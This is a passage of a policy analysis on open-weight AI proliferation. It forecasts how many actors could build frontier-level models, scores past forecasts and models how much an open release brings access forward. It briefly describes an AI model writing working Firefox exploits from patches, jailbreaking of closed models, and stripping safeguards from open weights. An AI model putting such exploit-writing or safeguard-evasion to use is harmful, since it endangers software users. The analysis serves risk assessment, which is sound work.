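A sudden jump at the frontier is a harder test of these lags than steady progress. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, said it was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could fix their software first.

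Hacking with a model requires finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw in an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because it helped users find many more of them but those users were spending far more on the search.

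Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Lambert expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to match closed ones in general, but thought they might catch up sooner in hacking because developers can teach a model to code using public data. AISI's measured lag of four to seven months supports two forecasts. Adding it to Mythos Preview's release date gives August to November 2026. But if open models are trailing the older trend, which would not reach Mythos Preview's level until about November, they would get there four to seven months after that, in the spring of 2027. AISI declined to choose between the forecasts and warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

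The strongest candidate for a match is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published in October, Lambert (2026) stood by his earlier judgement that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos's threshold "by all measures".

Epoch AI's evidence is less decisive. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count those months back from October, which gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, a window that includes Mythos Preview's release on 7 April. Counting back from GLM-5.3's own release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Even the later window would not prove that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos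 Preview, because Mythos Preview scored so far above its predecessors that any score between theirs and its own would be dated to 7 April.

Some claims that a model has matched Mythos also depend on which version of Mythos and which test they use. Testers ran some benchmarks on an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Zhipu's model was tested on CyberGym, where Epoch AI thinks the best models are already near the maximum score, so a good result there cannot show whether a model has matched Mythos or only come close.

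A direct trial in October showed that GLM-5.3 can write serious exploits. Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. In one attack, a user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to steal files from their computer. The task was easier than starting from nothing because the fixes showed where to look. The researchers did not report how Mythos Preview would have done on the same task.

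Eight months after Mythos Preview's release, an open model has much of Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, but the evidence does not show that it equals the April version. The forecast of spring 2027 already looks too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken GLM-5.3 in general ability, so the October measurement may understate what open models can do now.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training. In June, CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models at hacking. Two months of further training produced a large improvement. An estimator who counted only the developers able to pre-train a larger model would have missed this route.

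## Combining the steps and checking past forecasts

Combining the steps gives middle estimates for December 2026 of about 900 companies that could build a model of GPT-4's ability without distillation, and about 50 actors that would. For a training run of Grok 3's size, the middle estimates are about 15 that could and 8 that would. Each figure is a product of uncertain inputs, several of which are guesses. A forecaster who reasoned in a similar way about GPT-3 in 2022 made two estimates. One was too high by about a factor of two, and the other was less than half of what probably happened.

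### The GPT-4 level

An actor counts here if it could have had the model by December 2026 after a year of preparation. The table carries a low, a middle and a high value through each step.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies able to pay (assumption) | 600 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Skill fraction (assumption) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Could build without distillation** | 120 | 900 | 4,500 |
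| Extra companies able to pay if they distil | 1,200 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Their skill fraction (assumption) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Distillers added** | 240 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| **Could build, including distillers** | 360 | 2,700 | 11,700 |
| Willingness fraction, without distillers (assumption) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Would build** | 2 | 45 | 450 |

The estimate of 3,000 companies in the first row assumes that the final run costs $600,000 to $850,000, the middle price. If it cost $4 million, about five times as much, a power law with an exponent of 1 would leave about 600 companies able to pay. The high value of 9,000 allows for how rough the 3,000 estimate is, but not for a cheaper run, because savings from stronger teachers are counted in the distillation rows. If the run cost a third as much, three to five times as many companies could pay for it, so the number of extra companies would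 be two to four times the number in the first row.

The table leaves out governments. Most could afford the training run, but if 30% of the world's roughly 200 states could also find the staff, they would add only about 60 to the 900.

Multiplying all the low values together describes a case in which every guess is wrong in the same direction. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. A fairer range takes the ratio f between each input's middle value and its low (or high) value, and combines the ratios into one factor:

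F = exp(√(Σ (ln f)²))

For the lower end, f is 5 for the number of companies able to pay and 1.5 for the skill fraction, so F is about 5.3 and the estimate is about 170 companies. For the upper end, f is 3 and 1.7, so F is about 3.4 and the estimate is about 3,000. Including distillers, the same calculation gives about 500 to 8,600. These ranges are much wider than the earlier 600 to 1,500 and 1,800 to 3,900, which were calculated with the number of companies able to pay fixed at 3,000.

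The formula gives 7 to 180 actors that would build such a model. The low end is impossible, because about 30 developers have already built one. A second estimate multiplies those 30 by an allowance for builders missing from the public lists. Epoch AI's criteria for notable models exclude more than half of the models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP, which suggests doubling the 30 developers to get 60. An assumed allowance of one to five gives a range of 30 to 150. The middle values of the two estimates are 45 and 60, so 50 is a reasonable central estimate and 30 to 150 a reasonable range. Distillers probably add nobody to this count.

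Changing one input at a time shows which matters most.

| Change | Effect on the middle estimate of 900 |
|---|---|
| Companies able to pay, from 600 to 9,000 | 180 to 2,700 |
| Skill fraction, from 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 to 1,500 |
| Including distillers | 2,700 |
| Counting only the willing, with a fraction of 0.02 to 0.1 | 18 to 90 |

The number of companies able to pay has the largest range, and it depends mostly on the rate of software progress. If the compute needed had fallen 10× a year since March 2023 instead of 3×, the run would cost about a ninetieth as much. The same power law would then give about 270,000 companies able to pay and about 80,000 builders. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b makes that rate implausible over the whole period, but the example shows how sensitive the estimate is to the rate. One well-documented run from scratch to GPT-4's level would cost a few million dollars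 and reduce the uncertainty more than a better survey of companies would.

Choosing between "could" and "would" changes the answer about eighteenfold. A count published without that word is hard to interpret.

### A run of Grok 3's size

At this scale the estimator can start from a short list of named developers. The lower value of 7 is the number of American developers with enough chips, and the upper value of 12 adds five Chinese developers.

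| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with enough chips | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Skill fraction (assumption) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Companies that might rent (assumption) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Their skill fraction (assumption) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Could complete the run** | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| Developers' willingness fraction (assumption) | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Renters' willingness fraction (assumption) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
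| **Would complete the run** | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The weakest input is the guess that 30 companies could rent enough chips. If only 10 could, the middle estimate of how many actors could complete the training run falls from 15 to 11, and if 60 could, it rises to 21. The number of renters hardly affects how many actors would actually complete the run. The largest uncertainty in that estimate is how many Chinese developers have enough computing power. The middle estimate is 6 if none do and 10 if five do. An American decision about chip sales or foreign rentals could therefore change this estimate more than any improvement in training methods.

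### Known builders and the arrival curve

About 30 developers are known to have built a model at GPT-4's level, and about 900 could build one. A gap that large is less suspicious than it looks, because one also existed for GPT-3. In 2022, at least thousands of companies could afford to match GPT-3, and about ten actors had done so.

The arrival curve for GPT-4 is consistent with a small number of willing builders. OpenAI's model led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. On 8 March 2024, Willison's *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* listed models from four other vendors, all released within four weeks, that scored near or above GPT-4, bringing the total to five developers. Arena's ranking had about 16 developers at that level at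 the end of 2024 and about 27 in November 2026. So about 11 developers arrived in the roughly ten months after March 2024, and another 11 took the next 23 months.

The rate of new arrivals halved while the cost of the run kept falling. One likely reason is that nobody needed to build such a model any more. In late 2024 Willison described Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B as a GPT-4-class model that ran on his laptop. If free models discourage new builders, the willingness fraction will keep shrinking as the number able to build grows, and the count of known builders will become a less and less reliable guide to how many actors could build one.

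Arena may also be missing late arrivals, because a company with a specialized model has little reason to enter a chat contest. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in June that a growing number of organizations were releasing open models, including niche companies all over the world. A year earlier, a handful of mostly Chinese developers had dominated. Some of these organizations are modifiers, which an estimator could identify using the records that *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies on. Those records, from the model platform Hugging Face, show which models developers have used as the base for others.

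xAI is the only company publicly confirmed to have completed a training run of Grok 3's size. But Epoch AI treats five laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI) as the frontier of AI computing power in late 2025. If all five have completed such a run, the middle estimate of 8 requires three more builders among Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies, which is plausible.

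### Who followed GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best historical test because someone carefully counted the comparable models that followed it and then made a forecast. OpenAI described the model in May 2020. A survey of every candidate up to September 2022 found 13 comparable models, including GPT-3. They came from 11 developers, counting the Microsoft and Nvidia collaboration as one.

| Developer | First comparable model | Date |
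|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-3 | May 2020 |
| DeepMind (UK) | Gopher | finished December 2020 |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperClova | May 2021 |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | about June 2021 |
| Google (US) | LaMDA-PT | by September 2021 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 |
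| Meta (US) | OPT-175B | May 2022 |
| BigScience, led by Hugging Face | BLOOM | mid-2022 |
| Tsinghua University with Zhipu (China) | GLM-130B | August 2022 |

The other two models were DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished it seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and the Gopher paper claimed a better result on 81% of the tasks it compared. But DeepMind did not describe Gopher publicly until December 2021. Anyone counting from public announcements in early 2021 would have found one builder at this level when there were two.

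Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, and it came about 23 months after the original. The other developers wanted a large model of their own, often in their own language. Their models are equally good evidence of who could replicate GPT-3, so an estimator who looked only for copies would have waited almost two years for the first data point.

Most of the builders were large technology companies, but AI21 was a start-up that had raised about $34.5 million before it announced its model, so spending millions on a training run was a big risk. The groups without much money that succeeded all had a sponsor. A Tsinghua University group built GLM-130B on 96 servers with 768 A100 chips, all lent by Zhipu, and French research agencies paid for BLOOM's computing. The survey found no sign that a university, a volunteer group, a very small company or a government laboratory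 had matched GPT-3 on its own.

Judging which models belonged on the list was harder than it looks from the table. The surveyor was only 50% confident that HyperClova was as good as GPT-3. One published figure for HyperClova's training compute is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but two rough calculations from its size and data give about 5 × 10^23, nearly ten times as much. The surveyor excluded PanGu-alpha, built by Huawei and its partners, which has 207 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion but was trained with about a sixth of the compute and on far less text. LaMDA-PT was included, although it was probably somewhat weaker than GPT-3.

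### Scoring the 2022 forecast

The forecast based on this survey began with about ten actors. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model could match GPT-3 with a third of the original compute. The forecaster assumed that a threefold fall in price brings in ten times as many actors, which gave about 100 more by August 2024 if skill were no obstacle. The forecaster then intuitively reduced that to 20 to account for skill.

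Nobody seems to have counted the actors when the date came, but a rough count is possible. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024, and another 86 that might have been. That threshold is almost exactly the 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP needed to match GPT-3's performance under the Chinchilla law. Developers released 42 of the confirmed models in 2023. Five more months at that pace would bring the confirmed total to about 99 by August, and the total including the doubtful cases to about 204.

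These totals count models, so I divide them by the number of models per developer to estimate actors. Developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP average 2.75 models each. Developers of smaller models probably released fewer, so I assume a range of 2 to 2.75. The lowest result is 99 ÷ 2.75 = 36 actors and the highest is 204 ÷ 2 = 102. Subtracting the 11 actors that existed in 2022 leaves between 25 and 91 new ones, with a central estimate of about 50.

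By that count, the price-only forecast of 100 was too high by a factor of about two, and the forecast of 20, which allowed for skill, was too low by a factor of about two and a half. The evidence is uncertain enough that 100 could be nearly right, if most of the doubtful models qualify and few developers released more than two. The forecast of 20 is harder to defend, since even the lowest combination exceeds it.

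The rule that a threefold fall in price multiplies the number of actors by three to five would have done better. Applied to 11 developers, it gives 33 to 55 in total, or 22 to 44 new ones. That success is partly luck, because the forecaster considered only the saving from the Chinchilla law. Chips and data also improved over the two years, so the price actually fell more than threefold.

The allowance for skill was probably too severe because the forecaster made it just before ChatGPT increased interest in training language models. The survey's evidence runs to mid-November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the release, companies that had seen no reason to train a language model gained a reason to, and investors offered money to people who knew how. Both skill and interest were scarce in 2022, and the forecaster could not separate their effects using evidence of who had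 tried so far.

The same research also predicted that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. Counting from public announcements, the first plausible match for GPT-3 took about a year. The prediction held for GPT-4, whose first match also took about a year, but failed for o1-preview, which DeepSeek matched in about four months, or eight and a half on the stricter test.

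The 2022 findings about the kind of actor involved held up better than the numbers. Of the 81 confirmed models in 2024, companies alone built 71, universities alone built two, and government institutions built two.

### The catch-up study's prediction

The study that estimated a 20× yearly fall in the compute needed also made a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis' index after a training run of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The study predicted that a year later, the lowest-compute model to reach 65 would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic who disputed the study's method gave a central estimate of 3 × 10^23 and a narrower interval, from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

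The date has passed, but the prediction no longer has a clear meaning because Artificial Analysis changed the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June, on version 4.1 of the index, the best available model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 and the best open model scored 51. A cheap open model could score 65 on the old version, but no model had reached that score on the new version by June.

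The natural fix is to use the model as the threshold instead of the number. A scorer would look up DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version and find the model that now beats it with the least training compute. This requires reliable compute figures for small models released in 2026, which few developers publish.

The smaller of the two models in *Thomson* (2026) cannot confirm the prediction, whatever it scores, though someone checking the forecast carelessly could easily count it as a success. Its developers reported that it took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 35,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which is just below the predicted figure. But they made it by continuing to train an existing model, and their total leaves out the compute that went into the original.

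Even a clean result might not have been very informative, because the study's interval allows for a fall of 2× to 200×. The old rate of 3× a year gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is inside that interval, so the prediction would have counted as correct whether the study's rate or the older paper's was right. The critic's interval excludes 3×, so the critic's forecast would have been more informative to score.

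The change of index also affects anyone who uses GPT-4 as a fixed level. Version 4.1 is built around difficult recent tests. Models from 2023 score close to zero on these tests, and their ranking is unreliable. In one case, a small model called Solar Mini ranked above several stronger models of its time. To keep GPT-4's level fixed, an estimator needs a test that was hard for GPT-4 and not easy for any other model in 2023, and has to keep using the same version of that test.

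### Forecasts of models above 10^26 FLOP

Two forecasts from spring 2025 are due about now. Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 (10 to 80 across its scenarios), and Kumar and Manning's was 24 (12 to 38).

Only Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have published estimates above that line. All three date from 2025, so the count at the end of that year was at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 3 to 11. Three is far below both forecasts for the end of 2026, so both have failed if taken literally.

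Missing information probably explains most of the shortfall. Epoch AI has no estimates for the strongest models of 2026, while both forecasts used data from a period when analysts could estimate the compute of most important models. A better comparison would include a guess about the undisclosed runs. If each of the five laboratories at the computing frontier completed two to four new pre-training runs above 10^26 FLOP over 2025 and 2026, that would make 10 to 20 runs, and other developers might add a few. The true number would then be inside both forecast ranges but below both medians.

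There were reasons for both forecasts to be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, compared with 4.1-fold in Kumar and Manning's forecast. If growth was similar the year before, the world's new computing power by the end of 2026 was about 40% of what their calculation assumed.

Developers also changed how they used their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's because it was concentrating on post-training. Yet OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In the cost formula, K went up and Q went down. Forecasts of final-run size don't count compute that moves into experiments.

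The forecasts look better at the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had listed 33 models above that threshold by mid-2025. At the 2024 pace of two a month, there would be about 69 by the end of 2026, compared with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77. This threshold was easier to forecast because developers had already passed it many times and better information was available.

The comparison also gives a rough check on the number of actors. If developers average 2.75 models each, 10 to 20 runs above 10^26 FLOP would come from four to seven developers. Grok 3's run used more than four times that much compute, so the number of developers that have matched it should be no higher. Four to seven is in the lower half of the estimated 4 to 14 developers that would complete a run of Grok 3's size, which suggests the middle estimate of 8 may be slightly high.

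### Typical errors and the width of the range

Estimates based only on price tend to be too high, because they include organizations that never try to build the model. Counts from public records tend to be too low, especially at the frontier, where a developer can keep a model private for a year, as DeepMind did with Gopher. But counting models instead of actors nearly triples the count in Epoch AI's data, and including organizations that only modify existing models raises it further and makes training look cheaper than it is.

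Corrections based on intuition can be too large or too small. The fivefold discount for skill in 2022 was too large, and an estimator today might make the opposite mistake by assuming that AI coding agents have eliminated the need for skill. Willingness is the hardest input to forecast because a single product launch can change it within months.

The compute figures have wide margins of error. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, so by that standard alone the true figure could be well below 10^26 FLOP or far above it. A range for the number of runs above a threshold should be wide enough to still hold if any speculative estimate turns out to be on the wrong side of that threshold.

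The 2022 forecast was off by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over two years, even though it started from an unusually careful survey. An estimate of how many actors would build a model should probably allow for at least that much error in each direction. With a central estimate of 50, a factor of 2.5 gives 20 to 125. The known builders raise the lower end to 30, so the range of 30 to 150 is about as narrow as the evidence allows.

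The estimate of how many actors could build a model should have a wider range, because later events can't test it. There is no record of companies that could have matched GPT-4 but never tried, so the estimate can only be as good as its inputs, which support a range of 170 to 3,000. The range for developers able to complete a training run of Grok 3's size can be much narrower, because that count is based on a list of about a dozen names, each of which can be checked separately.

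Estimators should make their estimates easy to score. The 2022 forecaster tied the level to GPT-3 and gave a date, which allowed a rough verdict two years later. A list of the actors expected to reach that level would have allowed a precise one. An estimate made in December 2026 should record the reference model, the exact version of the test, the date, and the names of the actors expected to qualify.

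## From the count to the effect of an open release

About 50 actors would build a model of GPT-4's ability by December 2026, and most others who want one would eventually get it another way. An open release changes when they get it, so the number of builders alone does not measure the release's effect. That number affects the timing mainly through how soon another developer would have published an equivalent model.

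### Access brought forward

Without the release, an actor waits for its own model or for the next comparable open release, whichever comes first. The counterfactual contribution of the release is the sum of those waits:

C = Σ min(B_i, R, H)

The sum runs over every actor i that wants the capability and can afford to run the model. B_i is the number of months until actor i would have built its own, R is the number of months until the next comparable open release, and H is the length of the period the estimate covers. C is measured in actor-months of access.

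Suppose three actors want a newly published model and the estimate covers 12 months. A laboratory already has an equivalent, a company would finish one in three months, and a hospital would never train one. If another developer would have published a comparable model in five months, the laboratory gains nothing, the company gains three months of access and the hospital gains five. The release contributes eight actor-months in total.

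B_i refers to what an actor would do, so a company that could train a model but never would has to wait for R, as the hospital does. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, during the debate over Claude Mythos, that far fewer people can get the hardware to run a very large model than can download it, so the list of actors is shorter for such models. The formula leaves out the money a builder saves by downloading instead of training. It also counts a month of access the same for a hospital as for a criminal gang, so an analyst interested in harm or benefit has to weight each actor's months.

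### Why the indirect effect is larger

Suppose that 10,000 actors want a capability and 12 of them have already built it. A release gives those 12 nothing new, so the number of actors who gain the capability is about 0.1% (12 ÷ 10,000) below the total. If the number of builders mattered only for this subtraction, a tenfold error in it would make little difference.

But each of the 12 might also publish its model. If each builder has the same independent chance p of doing so in any month, the chance that at least one of n builders does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average wait in months is therefore:

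E[R] = 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^n)

With a monthly chance of 2% each, three builders give an average wait of 17 months and 12 give 4.6 months.

| Other builders | Chance of a release in a given month | Average wait | Average wait, counting at most 12 months | Actor-months over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 months | 10.8 months | 108,000 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 17 months | 8.8 months | 88,000 |
| 12 | 21.5% | 4.6 months | 4.4 months | 44,000 |
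| 30 | 45.5% | 2.2 months | 2.2 months | 22,000 |

With no time limit, going from three builders to 12 cuts the release's contribution by almost three-quarters. Over 12 months it cuts it by half, because waits longer than 12 months are counted as 12. An estimate of the contribution therefore means little unless it states the period. Mistakes about the number of builders matter most when that number is small. Confusing three builders with 12 changes the average wait by a year, while confusing 12 with 30 changes it by about ten weeks.

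The 2% rate is an illustration, and real developers vary widely in how likely they are to publish their weights. Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of their leading models, while Anthropic keeps its own private. Two developers that each have a 10% monthly chance of publishing give an average wait of 5.3 months, almost as short as the wait with 12 developers at 2%. An estimator who has a list of developers should give each its own rate, because adding ten that never publish would not shorten the wait.

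### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk against what exists now, whereas R depends on what others will publish later. Their analysis has six steps: naming the threat and who would carry it out, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, judging how easily defenders could adapt, and stating the uncertainties.

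The researchers applied the steps to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and nobody had shown that attackers were succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without special skills make such pictures of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much harder to assume since Mythos.

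The two measures can be combined. Marginal risk gives the extra harm h_i that actor i does in a month with the model, compared with a month with existing tools, and the counterfactual contribution gives the number of months:

Added harm = Σ h_i × min(B_i, R, H)

Releasing a dangerous model can add little harm if a rival is about to publish an equivalent. Releasing a model years ahead of its rivals also adds little harm if it is better only at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines, so their framework can account for a future open release. They warn that it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider the downsides of not releasing a model.

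OpenAI used two baselines when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to a "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. To answer the first question, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, giving it web browsing for biology tasks and training it on hacking challenges. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most biology evaluations.

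The first test is stricter because its baseline is fixed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability in biology as meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The second test's baseline is the best existing open model, which improves with every release. Because of this weakness, OpenAI's researchers recommended weighing absolute risk as well. R has the same weakness, so an estimator who reports a short wait should also report how dangerous the model is compared with the tools available on a fixed date.

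### The unilateralist's curse

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^n also appears in moral philosophy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider n agents who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the step's value with its own random error and acts only if its estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, p is the probability that an agent's error is large enough to make its estimate positive.

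Only one agent has to make that mistake. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance p that a given agent makes it is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50% with four agents and 87% with 12, even though every agent means well and none is biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

More builders therefore make any single release matter less, but they also make it more likely that somebody publishes a model that everyone should have kept private. If each builder has a 2% chance of releasing its model each month, the probability of at least one release within a year is 52% for three builders and 95% for 12. A developer may argue that its release adds little because 12 others could do the same, but this argument works only because someone is almost certain to release such a model.

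As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone. An agent can do this by supposing that it is the most optimistic of the group and considering what the others' caution implies. In their example, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act only if it estimates the step's value at more than 0.54 with two agents, or more than 1 with four.

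For AI developers, this would mean treating other builders' restraint as evidence of danger. That evidence is often weak, because the agents in the model act for the common good, while developers also have businesses to run. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models, so their restraint may be little evidence of risk. Moonshot, by contrast, had commercial reasons to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to host the model.

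### How the contribution fades and starts again

Releasing a model at a fixed capability level has less effect as time passes. As costs fall, more actors can build a model at that level, which shortens both B_i and R, and R is zero once somebody has published an adequate model. Several open models now outperform the GPT-4 of March 2023, so publishing another model at that level would give almost nobody earlier access. The number of companies able to build such a model, about 900, hardly affects this result.

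OpenAI's o1-preview illustrates the decline. DeepSeek published R1, the first open model to match it, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. If OpenAI had published the weights on the first day, it would have brought open access forward by about 4.3 months, or by 8.5 months under the stricter test that R1 did not pass at first. An equally capable open model released three months after o1-preview would have brought open access forward by 1.3 months. One released the day after R1 would have had no effect on the date.

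Each open release that is better than every existing open model makes a new contribution, but it adds access only to the capability levels between the previous best open model and itself. Heim and Pilz call the short time before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", and a release at its start contributes most. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this period began on 4 November 2026, and a month later no open model had beaten it. Moonshot has therefore brought access to the new levels forward by at least a month, and the final figure depends on who overtakes it and when.

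### Linked decisions

The average waits above assume that each builder decides independently, but governments and markets can influence many of their decisions in the same direction at once. Suppose the 12 builders face an even chance that a shared rule stops all of them from publishing for a year, and each otherwise has a 4% monthly chance of publishing. The average monthly chance per builder is still 2%, but the expected wait, counting at most 12 months, rises from 4.4 months to 7.3. With the same number of builders, a release now therefore contributes about two-thirds more, because it may be the only one that year.

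Chinese developers are the most important case, since they publish most of the strongest open models and answer to one government. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhipu publishes the weights of a fictional model with Mythos's abilities within hours of announcing it, as the company always had. An order from Beijing to keep such models private would rule out such a release by every Chinese developer at once. An estimator should therefore calculate the wait for an open release separately with and without such an order and then weight the two results, because the longer wait would be lost in a single average rate.

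### Builders that the release creates

An open release can also turn other actors into builders. They can study the model and train their own models on its outputs, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5, so a model expected to follow in a few months may depend on the release. An estimate of R has to exclude any future model that needs this release's outputs for training. Otherwise it would understate the release's effect because the release helped its successors.

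An open release also affects capability levels above its own. Suppose three developers could reach the next level on their own, and using the released model as a teacher raises that number to 12. At the same 2% monthly rate, the average wait for an open model at that level falls from 17 months to 4.6. Applying the formula only to the released level leaves out this 12-month reduction.

Free models also discourage some actors from training their own, as the slowing arrival of new developers at GPT-4's level suggests. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the help open models give developers who use them as teachers. That help probably matters more near the frontier, where developers are trying to move up, and discouragement probably matters more at older capability levels, where a free model is good enough.

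A published model can become more capable after its release even if the number of actors able to build one does not grow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a model with its rivals on release day does not settle how much harm it can do later, because others can train it further and strip its safeguards. The framework proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. Zhipu, for example, made GLM-5.3 by further training a base model whose weights were already public. Another organization with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same.

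### When every developer points to the others

If 12 developers publish equivalent models on the same day, no single release adds anything, because the other 11 would have supplied the model anyway. But if all 12 had held back and a thirteenth had published a year later, the other 9,988 interested actors would have waited 12 months. Together, the 12 releases therefore contributed about 120,000 actor-months of earlier access.

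An analyst can solve this by comparing the outcome if all 12 publish with the outcome if none does, and calculating the wait using only the builders outside the group. The result matters to anyone who can bind the group, such as a government or the members of an agreement. For a single developer with no influence over the others, the individual figure is still the right estimate of its own effect.

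Both large American developers address this problem in their safety policies, although those policies concern training and safeguards in general rather than open weights. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

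In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes a "collective action problem" and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also lists commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are following the same recommendations.

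Such conditional commitments work like a small-scale group policy, but they need some way to check on competitors. Open-weight developers have even less basis for coordinating. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to publish advanced models, and proposes tying the degree of openness to the results of a risk assessment. Without such a standard, each developer has to guess what the others will do, and may guess wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

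### Misuse of closed models

A closed model also gives attackers some access. Distillers have run thousands of fraudulent accounts, and users can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards with prompts (jailbreaking). If an attacker can already get a fraction *a* of a closed model's dangerous ability, an open release adds the remaining 1 − *a*. At *a* = 0.5, the release adds half as much as it would for an attacker who could get none of that ability from the closed model.

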